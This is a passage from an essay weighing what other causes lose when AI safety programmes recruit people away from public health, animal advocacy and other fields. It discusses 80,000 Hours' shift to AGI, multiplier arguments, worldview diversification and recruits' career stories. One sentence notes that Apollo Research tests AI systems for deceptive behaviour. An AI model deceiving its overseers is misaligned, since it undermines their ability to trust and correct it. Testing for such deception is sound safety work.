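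Programmes could learn a good deal about W from information they mostly already have. Thomas-Walters recommends comparing people who narrowly got into a programme with people who narrowly missed, and checking who works full-time on AI safety eighteen months later. The comparison is meant to measure the programme's effect on entry to the field, but looking up the rejected applicants would also show where those outside AI safety work. If most are writing advertising software, the work given up was probably worth little to anyone but their employers. If they are running clinical trials, a programme has a reason to ask who would have run those trials had it admitted them.

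## The view that the loss is small beside the gain

A funder can reasonably leave out W, the value of the work a recruit gives up, if it is tiny compared with what the recruit adds to AI safety. Many people in the field believe it is. They can believe this and still value work on public health or nuclear security, as long as they think AI safety is far more valuable at the moment.

In its current strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) argues that advanced AI could cause human extinction or leave humanity unable to shape its own future, yet only a few thousand people work on the problem, compared with millions on conventional social issues. It also thinks people can achieve a lot now, while governments and institutions are still forming the laws and norms around AI.

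The headcount is relevant because the first people in a field usually take the most useful tasks, so later arrivals add less. If each doubling of a field's workforce adds the same amount of value, one more person adds value in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number already there. If AI safety has 3,000 people and another field has 3 million, an extra person would then do 1,000 times as much good in AI safety, provided that doubling either field would be equally valuable. Nobody has measured whether real fields behave like this. People also leave particular fields rather than "conventional social issues" as a whole. A specialist in one rare class of pathogens may be leaving a field smaller than AI safety, in which case the same reasoning would favour staying.

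### The multiplier argument

The multiplier argument supports recruitment over direct work such as safety research. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal argues that recruiting one equally talented friend for life nearly doubles the recruiter's lifetime impact, because it adds almost a whole extra career.

Bergal names two premises. The first concerns how good the recruiter's own direct work would have been, and the evidence for it is mostly the intuitions of informed people. The second concerns how feasible it is to persuade people of similar talent, and for this Bergal has surveys and career stories. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research organisation Redwood Research, told Bergal he didn't know how many recent hires at such organisations could found a field-building group, but that those who could should strongly consider it. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt thinks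 direct work and recruitment support each other and that researchers should spend more of their time on recruitment. *AI safety undervalues founders* also appeals to multiplier effects, and its author, a founder and field-builder, declares a conflict of interest.

Neither premise is about what the friend would otherwise have done. The opportunity cost that Bergal discusses is the direct safety work the recruiter gives up. An appendix on possible harms lists misrepresenting important ideas to the public, putting off people who would have been sympathetic, and empowering people who make the field worse, but it doesn't list the work that other causes lose.

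Adding that loss to the argument is straightforward. Suppose the recruiter has 40 working years left and spends one of them on the friend, who then has 39. Let p be the chance of success, and let w be the value of a year of the friend's old work as a fraction of a year in AI safety. Ignoring replacements in both jobs, the gain in years of safety work is:

gain = p × 39 × (1 − w) − 1

| Chance of success | Old work worth nothing | Worth a tenth as much | Worth half as much |
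|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 38 | 34.1 | 18.5 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.76 | −0.03 |

If safety work is ten times as valuable as the old job, counting the old job reduces the gain by between a tenth and a fifth, which is far too little to defeat the argument. The argument fails when persuasion rarely works and the friend was already doing something half as valuable as safety work. A recruiter who approaches experienced people in other valuable fields may well face both conditions.

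### A reader's question about other careers

The reader who asked Bergal about people with experience in public health or in feeding the homeless had met dozens of people who seemed under pressure to work on AI, whatever their skills or interests. The reader found it strange to ignore what these people were already good at.

A commenter replied that AI safety needs operations staff, managers, recruiters and communications people as well as researchers, so experienced people can bring skills with them. The commenter also thought that many capable people stay out of the field because they underrate themselves. Kairos has tried to word its decision emails to nudge some applicants towards other options where they might do more good, while encouraging those who might read too much into a rejection. This takes W into account, at least informally, when a programme knows something about the individual.

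But the commenter's main argument was that "we're in an emergency" and that, although not everyone should drop their current work, "a lot of people should". On this view, doing good in a present job isn't enough reason to stay if someone could do much more good elsewhere. That is right, but an emergency only justifies moving people who can help with it. The reader doubted that someone who had spent ten years feeding the homeless could help, and the commenter's example of two doctors shows only that some people from public health can.

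### 80,000 Hours concentrates on AGI

In 2025, 80,000 Hours reorganised its work around artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but the effort it put into AI had varied. 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives three reasons for the decision: AGI could plausibly arrive soon, there was still time to influence the rules for it, and the organisation didn't have enough writers and researchers to cover AI well alongside everything else.

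The last reason is also an opportunity cost, since an article about another cause takes time that a writer could have spent on AI. 80,000 Hours would therefore do "little to no" research into careers in other areas. Its job board would still list jobs outside AI, though with a higher bar, because listing them takes little away from the search for AI jobs. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that other areas "will be more neglected" as a result, and suggested that someone else could start a careers organisation for biosecurity or nuclear security. It also denied that everyone trying to do as much good as possible should work on AI.

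80,000 Hours accepted that other fields would lose something but judged the change worthwhile. It didn't estimate how much they would lose. Much of the loss would be people who never entered those fields, and their absence is harder to notice than a resignation.

A reader whom the staff addressed as Rocky replied on the forum where 80,000 Hours had posted the announcement. Rocky doubted that small new projects could soon replace a service with thirteen years of refinement, a well-known name and the community's trust. Even if AI was going to transform the world in five years, Rocky argued, people who had spent their careers on nuclear risk needed to be doing their most effective work now, and biosecurity experts needed to be building defences against pandemics, whether or not they saw a connection with AI. Rocky wanted 80,000 Hours to launch its AI work under another name and keep at least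 a lean version of the old service.

A member of staff replied that nuclear and biological risks were still very important, and that 80,000 Hours had recently updated its material on both and added some on mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Work on such risks would still count under the new strategy if it helped the world cope with advanced AI. The organisation might still create a separate AI website, but it had to decide what to do with its existing staff and website, and the existing website didn't convey how urgent the organisation thought AI was. The staff member accepted that the risks to other causes were real but thought them less severe than Rocky did, partly because the general career guide would stay online.

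The reply is reasonable about where the next hour of staff time should go, but it deals less well with the loss of a route into other fields. Old articles go out of date, and a reader who wants to enter nuclear security may need an introduction or a conversation more than an article. How much this matters depends on how many people would have entered those fields through 80,000 Hours, and neither side gave a number.

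### What has happened since

80,000 Hours has become less confident that AGI will arrive by 2030. In January 2026 it changed the reference to that date in its announcement to "within the next decade". It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period more than a 50% chance. A forum user, untanglerfish, had asked it to commit in advance to broadening its focus if AI investment or progress fell short of specific levels. 80,000 Hours had said only that it would identify signs that the strategy was going wrong.

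The later dates haven't led 80,000 Hours to broaden its work. Its May 2026 strategy still concentrates on advanced AI, including biological risks that AI makes worse. It calls itself cause-neutral, meaning it would change its focus if it stopped believing AI was the most pressing problem. It has also grown. Its *Half-year update*, which covers the end of 2025, reports 50 staff and a new edition of the career guide with two extra chapters on AI. Koehler (2026) then advertised eight more posts.

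These publications don't show clearly what other fields have lost. The update attributes around 181 new placements to the job board but doesn't separate AI jobs from the rest. 80,000 Hours (2025) admitted that keeping its review of 2023 to mid-2025 short had made it more positive.

Some other routes have opened or expanded. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* argues for a new fellowship in defence against engineered pandemics. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) describes the expansion of a fund that, among other things, helps people move into high-impact careers. The fund began in 2022, so it isn't simply a response to the change at 80,000 Hours. It granted just over $30 million in its first four years. By comparison, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 alone for technical AI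 safety, security and field-building.

### How large the ratio must be

In the basic calculation, a recruit adds S − S' to AI safety and takes W − W' from the old field. To decide whether the person should move, it is enough to know that the gain is larger than the loss. A published figure that ignores the loss is accurate only if the gain is much larger. If the gain is twice the loss, the published figure is double the true one. If it is ten times the loss, the figure is about 11% too high, and at a hundred times the error is 1%, far smaller than the other uncertainties in these estimates. The loss can therefore be ignored for most purposes once the ratio reaches about ten, although a grant that only just meets a funder's standard may need a higher ratio.

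The ratio of gain to loss for a particular recruit can be very different from the ratio between average jobs in the two causes. Suppose an average year of work in AI safety is worth 100 times an average year in the old field. The gain is then 100, multiplied by how well the recruit performs compared with an average safety worker and by the share of their work that nobody else would have done. The loss is 1, multiplied by the same two factors for the recruit's work in the old field.

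| Recruit, all numbers invented | Gain to AI safety | Loss to old field | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in both jobs; others would have done half the work in each | 100 × 1 × 0.5 = 50 | 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 49.5 |
| A tenth as good as average in safety, five times as good in the old job | 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 | 1 × 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The same person, but others would have done 90% of their safety work | 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 | 1 × 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 | −1.5 |

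The average ratio between the causes is 100 in every row, but the recruit's own ratio falls from 100 to 2 and then to 0.4. An employer with good candidates would probably not hire the person in the last row. But if that person has already resigned to apply, their old field still loses and AI safety gains nothing, however large the ratio between the causes.

General ability is less of a problem for the view than specialised experience. A clever, hard-working person will probably do well in either field, so S and W rise together and the ratio stays about the same. Twenty years of experience with how a health ministry works may raise W a great deal but S hardly at all.

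Defenders of broad recruitment have a good answer, which is that nobody can reliably pick out the best recruits in advance. 80,000 Hours assumes that a few people account for much of the impact in the most important areas. Suppose that 100 people move and each costs their old field 2 units. Ten of them add 100 units each to AI safety, and the other 90 add half a unit each:

10 × 100 + 90 × 0.5 − 100 × 2 = 845

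Ninety of the hundred moves did harm, but recruiting all hundred people was far better than recruiting nobody. If the programme could have identified the ten successful recruits and recruited only them, it would have gained 980 units. It would be foolish to close the programme because most of its recruits would have done more good in their old jobs, but the 135 units it lost on the other 90 are a reason to improve its selection. If its staff gave W no value, they would count those 90 as small successes and have no reason to turn them away.

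### Short timelines

Some people go further and think that work on other causes is nearly useless if transformative AI is only a few years away. They argue that a superintelligence would either cure malaria or kill the people malaria charities had saved, depending on whether it behaved well, and that the upheaval would make today's plans obsolete in either case.

This is too strong. An insecticide-treated bed net protects people for about three years, so even if AGI arrived in five years, most of the net's benefit would come first. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone should still expect the benefits of health work to last in the other 90% of cases. Curing a disease also takes more than discovering a drug. Effective HIV drugs already exist, but people still die because they have no clinic or because a government has cut the budget. Some work in other fields would also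 help people cope with the arrival of advanced AI. Better pandemic defences, for example, would help if AI made it easier to design a pathogen.

Short timelines do lower W, especially for slow work. Suppose a health programme would produce one unit of benefit a year for ten years, but AGI arrives after five years and has an 80% chance of making the rest pointless. The expected benefit falls by 40%, from 10 units to 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6. Under the same assumptions, a laboratory project that would produce all its results after the fifth year keeps only a fifth of its expected value.

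A more careful defender can accept all this and still argue that AI safety work outweighs other work. Health work could keep its full value and still be worth a hundredth as much as safety work. But that argument depends on the relative value of the causes, and short timelines support it only if they make safety work more valuable or the alternative less valuable.

They also weaken the multiplier argument, which relies on the recruit having a long career. If only five years are left, and a recruiter spends one of them recruiting a friend who needs another to train, the friend can do three years of useful work. A 10% chance of success is then worth 0.3 years, which is less than the year the recruiter spent, even if the friend's old job was worthless. With 40 years left, the same chance is worth nearly four years. A course that reaches hundreds of people can do much better, but the time they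 take to become useful still matters.

One commenter on Bergal's essay described people, including some university students, who were doing useful work less than a year after getting involved. The commenter saw short timelines as mainly a problem for programmes aimed at much younger people, such as high-school students. Another replied that even high-school students sometimes take less than a year. These are observations by people in the field, who presumably remember the quick successes best.

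### Whether newcomers can still contribute

Another commenter thought that perhaps half the people who start working on AI safety in the next year will never become as good at AI research as the best AI systems. The commenter expected AI to start outperforming top experts in 2028, and would already give less priority to the early stages of recruitment.

Another commenter replied that very little of the field's impact comes from research, and that more comes from helping people understand the situation or building tools that help governments and companies coordinate. Recruits would also use AI themselves, so they wouldn't need five years of research experience to be useful. The first commenter accepted that policy and communications work was much less exposed, but thought newcomers who couldn't contribute to research would struggle to find mentors and collaborators. The commenter added that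 people without enough background knowledge might end up managing AI agents, a job that another AI agent could soon do.

Another participant in the discussion expected far more money for AI safety soon, much of it from donors at the AI company Anthropic. They thought the main shortage would then be of capable people to fund, and that field-building should start early because it takes time. If they were right, S could stay high for people who can run projects, even as AI takes over more of the research.

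The value of the old job may change too. AI that overtakes new safety researchers would probably overtake many researchers in other fields around the same time, so both S and W would fall. AI is less likely to replace someone who runs a shelter or vaccinates children. A recruit from that sort of work might do only a year or two of useful safety research after giving up a job that people would need for much longer. If they can go back, the old field loses that year or two rather than a whole career. Going back may be harder for field-builders. *Building the field of AI safety* lists as a drawback of such jobs that they do relatively little for a person's career outside AI safety.

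## The view that the loss should be subtracted

Some people who want W subtracted don't dispute that AI safety matters most. Before 80,000 Hours reorganised around AGI, a doctor on the effective altruism forum asked the organisation to give 20–30% of its material to near-termist causes, which help people and animals alive today. The first such causes on its list of problems came 19th and 20th. The doctor assumed, for the sake of argument, that causes concerned with the long-term future were by far the most important, but argued that some readers would never work on them because they were unconvinced by the reasoning or too far into a medical career to take up machine learning. Those readers could still have moved to a much better job in health if the website had helped them find one.

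Staff replied that they had too few people to cover everything, and that Probably Good, a newer careers organisation, was already trying a different approach.

### Experience that doesn't transfer

The doctor ended with what they called a cheap shot. One career change that 80,000 Hours was especially proud of was a move from global health to biosecurity. Surely, the doctor wrote, 80,000 Hours could have found someone who had been planning to work for a big drug company. Biosecurity might gain as much from either person, but the second would be giving up less valuable work.

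A commenter disagreed, arguing that the move from global health could still be better if biosecurity careers do many times as much good and people in global health are slightly more talented, altruistic or hard-working than other recruits. It could also be better if they weren't doing the most effective health work, since they would give up less by leaving.

The point about talent is stronger than it looks. Suppose an average year of work is worth 20 units in biosecurity, 2 in global health and 0.2 at the drug company, and ignore replacements. If the health worker is 10% more able in any job, the two moves are equally good:

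From the drug company: 20 − 0.2 = 19.8

From global health: 1.1 × (20 − 2) = 19.8

The doctor accepted the logic but answered that someone might be exceptionally good at global health, with expertise, passion and contacts that they couldn't take into biosecurity. Those advantages would at least reduce the gain from moving them. Suppose the health worker is 20% more able in general, and experience triples what they achieve in health. Biosecurity now gains 24 units and health loses 7.2, for a net gain of 16.8. The drug company's recruit is now the better choice, but moving the health worker still does a lot of good. If they missed their old work and achieved only half as much in the new job, the net gain would fall to 4.8. It would turn negative if the two causes were close enough in value. With biosecurity at 5 units a year instead of 20, the same unhappy recruit would add 3 units there while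 health lost 7.2, for a net loss of 4.2.

Economists call the underlying idea comparative advantage. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* illustrates it with two people, Carlie and Dave, and two jobs, each with room for one person. Carlie would produce 2 units in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave would produce 1 or 4. Putting Carlie in outreach and Dave in research produces 8 units in total, while the reverse produces 6. Dave should do research even though Carlie is better at it, because he gives up only 3 units by doing so and she would give up 5.

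If the research job is in AI safety and the outreach job is in public health, a fellowship that picks whoever will do the best safety work picks Carlie, and the world is 2 units worse off than if it had picked Dave. This is a weakness in selecting on S alone, even if the importance of AI safety is not in doubt.

This depends on Dave being available. 80,000 Hours thinks comparative advantage matters when people respond to one another's choices and either extra people in the same job add less or different jobs depend on each other. If Dave insists on outreach whatever happens, Carlie should do research, because a second outreach worker adds nothing. If Carlie stays at a health department, the department won't send Dave to AI safety instead. But a fellowship that receives applications from both can choose between them, and with hundreds of applicants it will often find someone like Dave.

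For a funder, then, this is usually a reason to ask a programme to select different people rather than to refuse it money. The exception is a programme that recruits only senior specialists from a field that badly needs them. It has no applicants like Dave to choose instead, and if its average applicant would do more good by staying in the field, only part of the programme would be worth funding even with better selection.

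### Doubt about which cause comes first

So far we have taken the value of each cause as given. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thought a large funder should be much less sure of it. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour one kind of giving. These beliefs may concern facts, morality or how to reason under uncertainty, and are often hard to separate. On the figures Karnofsky used, campaigns against cages for hens did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best malaria charity if a year of a hen's life counts as much as a year of a human's, and no good if hens don't count.

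Karnofsky's case against a funder putting all its money behind its best guess relies on diminishing returns. For causes such as AI risk, the rough intuition was that, past a certain point, ten times the money achieves only twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews and one is five times as good as each of the others. Funding all ten equally achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units, while putting all the money into the best achieves 5 × 2 = 10. Concentrating the money achieves more only if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others, and Karnofsky accepted that the argument fails when one is better by orders of magnitude.

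The same arithmetic applies to people. If ten times as many recruits would only double what AI safety achieves, some of them should stay where they are, even though AI safety ranks first. This could lead a funder to refuse a grant to a good programme because the field already has enough programmes. Whether AI safety has reached that point is a question of fact. In 2016 Karnofsky expected returns to fall steeply beyond tens of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team alone now gives away more than that, but the field has far more organisations and jobs than it did then, so the level at which returns fall steeply is presumably higher now.

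Karnofsky also asked what people with different values would agree to before they knew which of them would be rich. They might agree that whoever became rich would put some money into everyone's favourite causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. One can imagine a similar agreement about recruitment, in which the richest cause doesn't recruit the few people whom the others would find hardest to replace. AI safety would give up little compared with what the other causes would keep.

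Funders have used worldview diversification to divide their money. In January 2018 Open Philanthropy planned to split its funds into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. It expected to recommend at least half for improving the long-term future and about 10% for straightforward charity, such as the health programmes GiveWell recommends. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. Coefficient Giving generally divides money among them according to how credible it finds each, without using a common measure, and accepts that this will not do the most good by any single standard.

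Separate buckets don't protect the people who work in those causes. The funder judges catastrophic-risk grants by that bucket's own standard, under which the loss of a good malaria researcher hardly matters. It could pay for a malaria programme from one bucket and for recruiting the programme's best researcher from another, and both grants could look excellent. The separation makes W easier to overlook. A funder that takes both worldviews seriously ought to subtract the loss from the value of the recruitment grant, or at least ask the health bucket's staff what they think of it.

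Open Philanthropy considered a hypothetical case in which hens are valued so highly that campaigns against cages do as much good per dollar as improving five years of human life. A treatment for a rare disease then turns up that would improve 2 million years of human life for $1 million, or two years per dollar. That is less than half as good as the campaigns, but about 1,000 times as good as the usual health grant. Open Philanthropy saw a strong intuitive case for funding the treatment anyway, because the opportunity was so unusual by the standards of people who care mainly about humans. By the same reasoning, a programme should leave someone in post if their departure would be a disaster by the standards of their own field, even if AI safety would gain more than that field would lose.

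### Putting numbers on the doubt

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) reject the idea that people who are unsure which moral theory is right should simply follow the one they find most likely. In one of their cases, Sophie gives 60% credence to utilitarianism and 40% to a rival theory, so under that rule she does what utilitarianism recommends. She then learns that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions and gives each 30%, which makes the rival the theory she finds most likely. Both versions still recommend the same act as before, so the discovery shouldn't have changed her decision.

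Following a favourite theory also ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose rating each option according to each theory, averaging the ratings weighted by the credence in each theory, and choosing the option with the highest average. They call this maximising expected choiceworthiness. They argue that, if the theories' verdicts are comparable, moral uncertainty should be treated the way people usually treat uncertainty about facts.

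Take a public health worker who could spend the next year in AI safety, again ignoring replacements. On the AI-first view, a year of safety work is worth 100 years of health work. On the rival view, it is worth a fifth of a year. If c is the funder's credence in the AI-first view, the expected gain in years of safety work is:

c × (1 − 0.01) + (1 − c) × (1 − 5)

The lost year of health work costs 0.01 years of safety work on the first view and 5 on the second. In years of health work, the sum is:

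c × (100 − 1) + (1 − c) × (0.2 − 1)

| Credence in the AI-first view | Expected gain in years of safety work | Expected gain in years of health work |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 89 |
| 80% | About 0 | 79 |
| 70% | −0.5 | 69 |
| 50% | −1.5 | 49 |

Measured in safety work, the move is good at 90% credence and bad at 50%. Measured in health work, it is excellent throughout and would do harm only if the credence fell below 1%. The ratios are the same in both columns, but the first column assumes that the two views agree about the value of a year of safety work and disagree about health, while the second assumes that they agree about health and disagree about safety work.

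Open Philanthropy faced the same problem when comparing hens with humans. It found one of the scales more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing between them. In this case the second scale seems closer to the actual dispute, because nearly everyone agrees that saving a child from malaria is good, but they disagree about whether safety research will prevent a catastrophe. Someone who gives the AI-first view an even chance and accepts the ratio of 100 should therefore still want the health worker to move.

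Karnofsky would distrust the 100. Some people argue for focusing on the far future even if there is a 99% chance that the arguments for it are wrong, because so much is at stake if they are right. Karnofsky found several worldviews plausible and tended to think of their expected value as "in the same ballpark". Suppose, then, that the AI-first view makes a year of safety work worth only 3 years of health work, and that this particular worker is twice as good as average at health and average at safety. In years of average health work, the sum becomes:

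At 90%: 0.9 × (3 − 2) + 0.1 × (0.2 − 2) = 0.72

At 50%: 0.5 × (3 − 2) + 0.5 × (0.2 − 2) = −0.4

The verdict now also changes on the more natural scale, at a credence of about 64%. Doubt about priorities matters most for people who are unusually good at their old jobs, and much less if a competent successor takes over.

It can also favour a recruit who is not the best choice on either view. In another case from *Moral Uncertainty*, Susan has to choose a medicine and thinks it equally likely that the welfare of chimpanzees matters a great deal or not at all. Each of two options is right on one view and extremely wrong on the other. A third is slightly wrong on both, and *Moral Uncertainty* concludes that she should choose it. A fellowship makes a similar choice when it turns down the head of a vaccination programme and takes a commercial software engineer. The engineer may be a little worse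 for AI safety, but health loses nothing. Where such people are available, doubt about priorities changes whom the programme approaches. Where they aren't available, a funder whose confidence is close to 50% and who thinks the causes roughly comparable has a good reason to refuse the grant.

### Using up a shared community

A programme can also deprive other causes of people it never recruits. University groups, conferences and introductory websites bring in newcomers who haven't yet chosen a cause. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* describes the "tragedy of the commons" that can arise when many people rely on a shared resource. For example, each country gains by letting others cut carbon emissions, so all of them cut too little. The article advises members of a community to consider "community capital", the community's potential to have an impact in future, and warns against "single-player"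 thinking, which assumes that nobody else will react to one's actions.

An AI safety recruiter at a university group is in much the same position as one of those countries. Steering this year's students towards AI helps AI safety immediately. If students interested in malaria or animals then stop coming, most of the loss falls on other causes.

AI safety and biosecurity may bear some of the loss as well. One researcher on global catastrophic risks found 80,000 Hours in 2019 while at medical school, with global health in mind, and estimated a 20–40% chance that they wouldn't have applied for its advice if they had known how longtermist it was. A younger forum user, whom 80,000 Hours had helped to move from clinical medicine towards biosecurity, thought they would probably never have joined the community if they had met the AI-focused version first. These are two people's guesses about their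 own past. Their cases also show that the broad version of 80,000 Hours drew people out of medicine too, so it did little to protect health from losses.

After the change of 2025, a gloomier forum essay described a "tidal wave" of people who had once called themselves effective altruists and now said only that they worked on AI safety. Fewer of them compared causes, debated population ethics or thought hard about factory farming. The author worried that they would become unable to notice if they had chosen wrongly, and that someone whose talents and drive suited work for animals would never find out. The essay opens with a retreat where only three or four of about 25 people were vegetarian, but the author says the retreat is partly fictional, so it isn't evidence of how far the change has gone.

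The head of 80,000 Hours' web programme shared several of these worries but denied that the organisation had declared the analysis finished. It had always needed some proxy for doing good, which used to be career changes in general and was now helping people to make AGI go well. Its internal plan was for readers to learn how to compare options by their impact as well as about AI, even though this made the website more complicated and would put some people off. The chief executive had recently spent several weeks considering which problems within AI were most pressing.

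This is a good answer to the charge that 80,000 Hours had stopped thinking about priorities. It is less useful to a student choosing between AI safety and malaria, because most of the comparisons it describes are between problems within AI. 80,000 Hours still lists global health and factory farming among its core problems, and its advisers see people interested in other causes, though they set a higher bar for people not mainly interested in AI. The head of the web programme guessed that 80,000 Hours would contribute at least slightly less to the growth of effective altruism than if it had kept expanding its old programmes, though it might still contribute about as much as in the past.

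Some people think there was little left to use up. One forum user argued that the announcement only made official what had long been true: money went to other causes, but the most influential and engaged people had always concentrated on AI. The user preferred the honesty because it lets newcomers see what they are joining. Neither the user nor the essay gave figures for how many people work on each cause, so it is hard to say how much of the community's attention moved to AI recently and how much was already there.

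Other organisations may take over some of the lost work. When 80,000 Hours announced the change, it said it was glad that Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good existed. The younger forum user wished 80,000 Hours had given notice so that such groups could prepare.

People who worry about talent in other causes don't necessarily blame AI safety. Balderson (2026), in *AI, Talent, and the Future of Animal Advocacy*, expects AI to weaken the economic case for junior roles, so fewer people would be trained for senior ones. Animal groups might then rely more on experienced people from technology and consulting, some of whom AI safety programmes also want. Kankyoku (2026), in *Preparing the Animal Movement for AGI*, suggests that the animal movement, which has about $300 million a year worldwide, may no longer be short of money, and links this to frontier AI companies. If both are right, W will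 rise for experienced advocates, because there will be money for projects but too few people to run them. It may fall for beginners, who could struggle to find a job in animal advocacy anyway.

A funder can test the argument about shared institutions on a single grant. Suppose a university group guides 20 students a year into useful careers, 8 in AI safety and 12 in other causes. A new grant would turn it into an AI safety group that guides 11 students a year into safety and none into other causes. The grant adds 3 careers and removes 12, so it does good only if a safety career is worth more than four times as much as one of the others. If half of the 12 would still enter those careers with help from Probably Good or a similar organisation, a safety career need only be worth more than twice as much. A funder who thinks the ratio is 100 will convert the group, but one who thinks it is 3 will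 first want to know what the 12 would do. Funding a second group instead might add the same 3 safety careers while the first keeps guiding students into other causes. It would cost more, and some students would presumably still move from one group to the other.

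## What recruits would otherwise have done

Few organisations have published what their recruits say they would otherwise be doing, but some have published what influenced people, where participants worked beforehand and whether they were already planning to enter AI safety. Each of these gives some clue to W.

### Coefficient Giving's surveys

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team ran similar surveys in 2020 and 2023. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, each went to a few hundred people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to, including employees of AI companies, staff at safety and policy organisations and promising people early in their careers. In one section, the team asked them to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their career path. Some answers, such as "my partner" or "inherent curiosity", had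 nothing to do with any programme.

In 2023, 60% of respondents listed at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. Of the 329 people in the published table, 82 (25%) named university groups, 66 (20%) named 80,000 Hours and 38 (12%) named the effective altruism conferences. Only six named MATS, which was then very new.

The survey answers describe what influenced people to enter AI safety. They don't measure the value of what people left, and a respondent who would have entered the field anyway can still list a university group as an influence. The survey also covered only people who had entered the field or looked likely to. It leaves out someone who heard the same arguments at university and became an epidemiologist, although that person's career would be good evidence of what the others might have done.

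Bergal warns that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do capacity-building themselves, and that respondents knew who was running the survey, which may have made them think of Coefficient Giving's grantees. Both problems probably make the 60% too high. Bergal also warns that staff sorted the answers into categories by hand and somewhat subjectively. The results mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, so they are a poor guide to which programmes matter most now. Bergal says the team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data.

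We can still infer something about W from the ranking. If university groups were the most common influence, many respondents must have encountered AI safety before they had a career to leave. They gave up a plan, often a vague one, so no employer saw them resign and their CVs won't show which field they would otherwise have entered.

### Nine career stories

Bergal also asked nine people whose work Bergal considers impactful how they came to do it and which influences mattered most. Bergal admits to somewhat cherry-picking them. The answers are useful mainly for showing how hard it is to tell from a CV what someone would otherwise have done.

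Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, is the only one of the nine who names a specific job offer they might have taken instead. Nanda had expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a full-time job at Jane Street, a trading firm, but instead spent a year doing AI safety internships and then received an offer from Anthropic. Jane Street presumably hired another good graduate, so the loss to the world was probably small, unless Nanda would have given away a large part of a trader's salary.

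Ryan Kidd, who now runs MATS, became interested in AI risk while doing a doctorate in physics at the University of Queensland. MATS lists the doctorate as completed, so whatever he gave up came afterwards, and it might not have been physics. Before AI, his interests had already moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter, the collapse in temperatures that could follow a nuclear war. That is a small field, so losing him might have mattered more there than in physics, but it is unclear whether he would have stayed in it.

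Marius Hobbhahn's CV is even more misleading, because he looks like a loss to academic machine learning but already planned to work on AI safety. Someone gave him a book on superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015, and he took his master's and a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work. By the time he went through MATS in early 2023, he had paused the doctorate and started safety research on a grant. He then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. His most likely alternative was another job in AI safety, so W, as a loss to another field, was close to zero. The gain may still have been large, since he says Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS.

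Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, imagines having been "more depressed and confused about what I should do" without Harvard's AI safety group. That may be a more typical answer for a student. No grantmaker could put a figure on that alternative, but it would be wrong to assume instead that Kaufman would have had the best career open to a talented Harvard student.

### Where participants were working

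Programmes that teach technical skills often report participants' occupations. ARENA, which runs a course of about five weeks in London on machine learning for AI safety, has published them for both of its 2026 courses held so far in the year to June. ARENA drew heavily on software engineers in January, while ARENA drew more on academics in May:

| Occupation on joining ARENA | January–February 2026 | May–June 2026 |
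|---|---|---|
| AI safety work or fellowships | 3 | 8 |
| Doctoral students | 7 | 8 |
| Other full-time students | 6 | 2 |
| Software engineers | 7 | 1 |
| Cybersecurity | 1 | 1 |
| Data science | 1 | 0 |
| Effective altruism field-building | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 4 | 6 |

(The first column adds up to 30, one more than the number of participants ARENA gives elsewhere.)

Eleven of these people were already in AI safety, so the course didn't draw them away from another field. Eight were software engineers, most of whom probably worked on commercial products. Nearly half were students of some kind. The second group also included postdoctoral researchers, and its members came from fields ranging from epidemiology and neuroscience to particle physics. ARENA was pleased to attract academics who were ready to take the risk of leaving academia. Losing an epidemiologist may matter more than losing a particle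 physicist, but ARENA doesn't say how many came from each field or describe their research.

A recruit's current occupation is also only a rough guide to what they would otherwise have done. A doctoral student in their last year has to find something else soon, and many physicists end up in finance or technology companies. Someone who has just been laid off has no job to give up. This may be fairly common. In the interviews with experienced newcomers and AI safety employers, five people linked the rise in applicants partly to recent job losses in government, non-profits and large technology companies. For those applicants, W is the value of the next job they would have found.

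The Horizon Fellowship helps people with technical or other expertise move into emerging technology policy work in and around the US federal government. Its own description, in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026), lists engineers, data scientists, historians, lawyers and doctors among past fellows. Over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. The description gives no numbers for each profession, so it is unclear how common doctors are.

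Not every Horizon fellow moves into AI. Horizon lists the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology among its employers, and a doctor there might still work on something close to health. A doctor who applies for a policy fellowship has also probably been thinking about leaving the clinic for a while. If Horizon had turned them down, they might have left their patients anyway for a job at a health ministry or a think tank.

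### People who were already on their way

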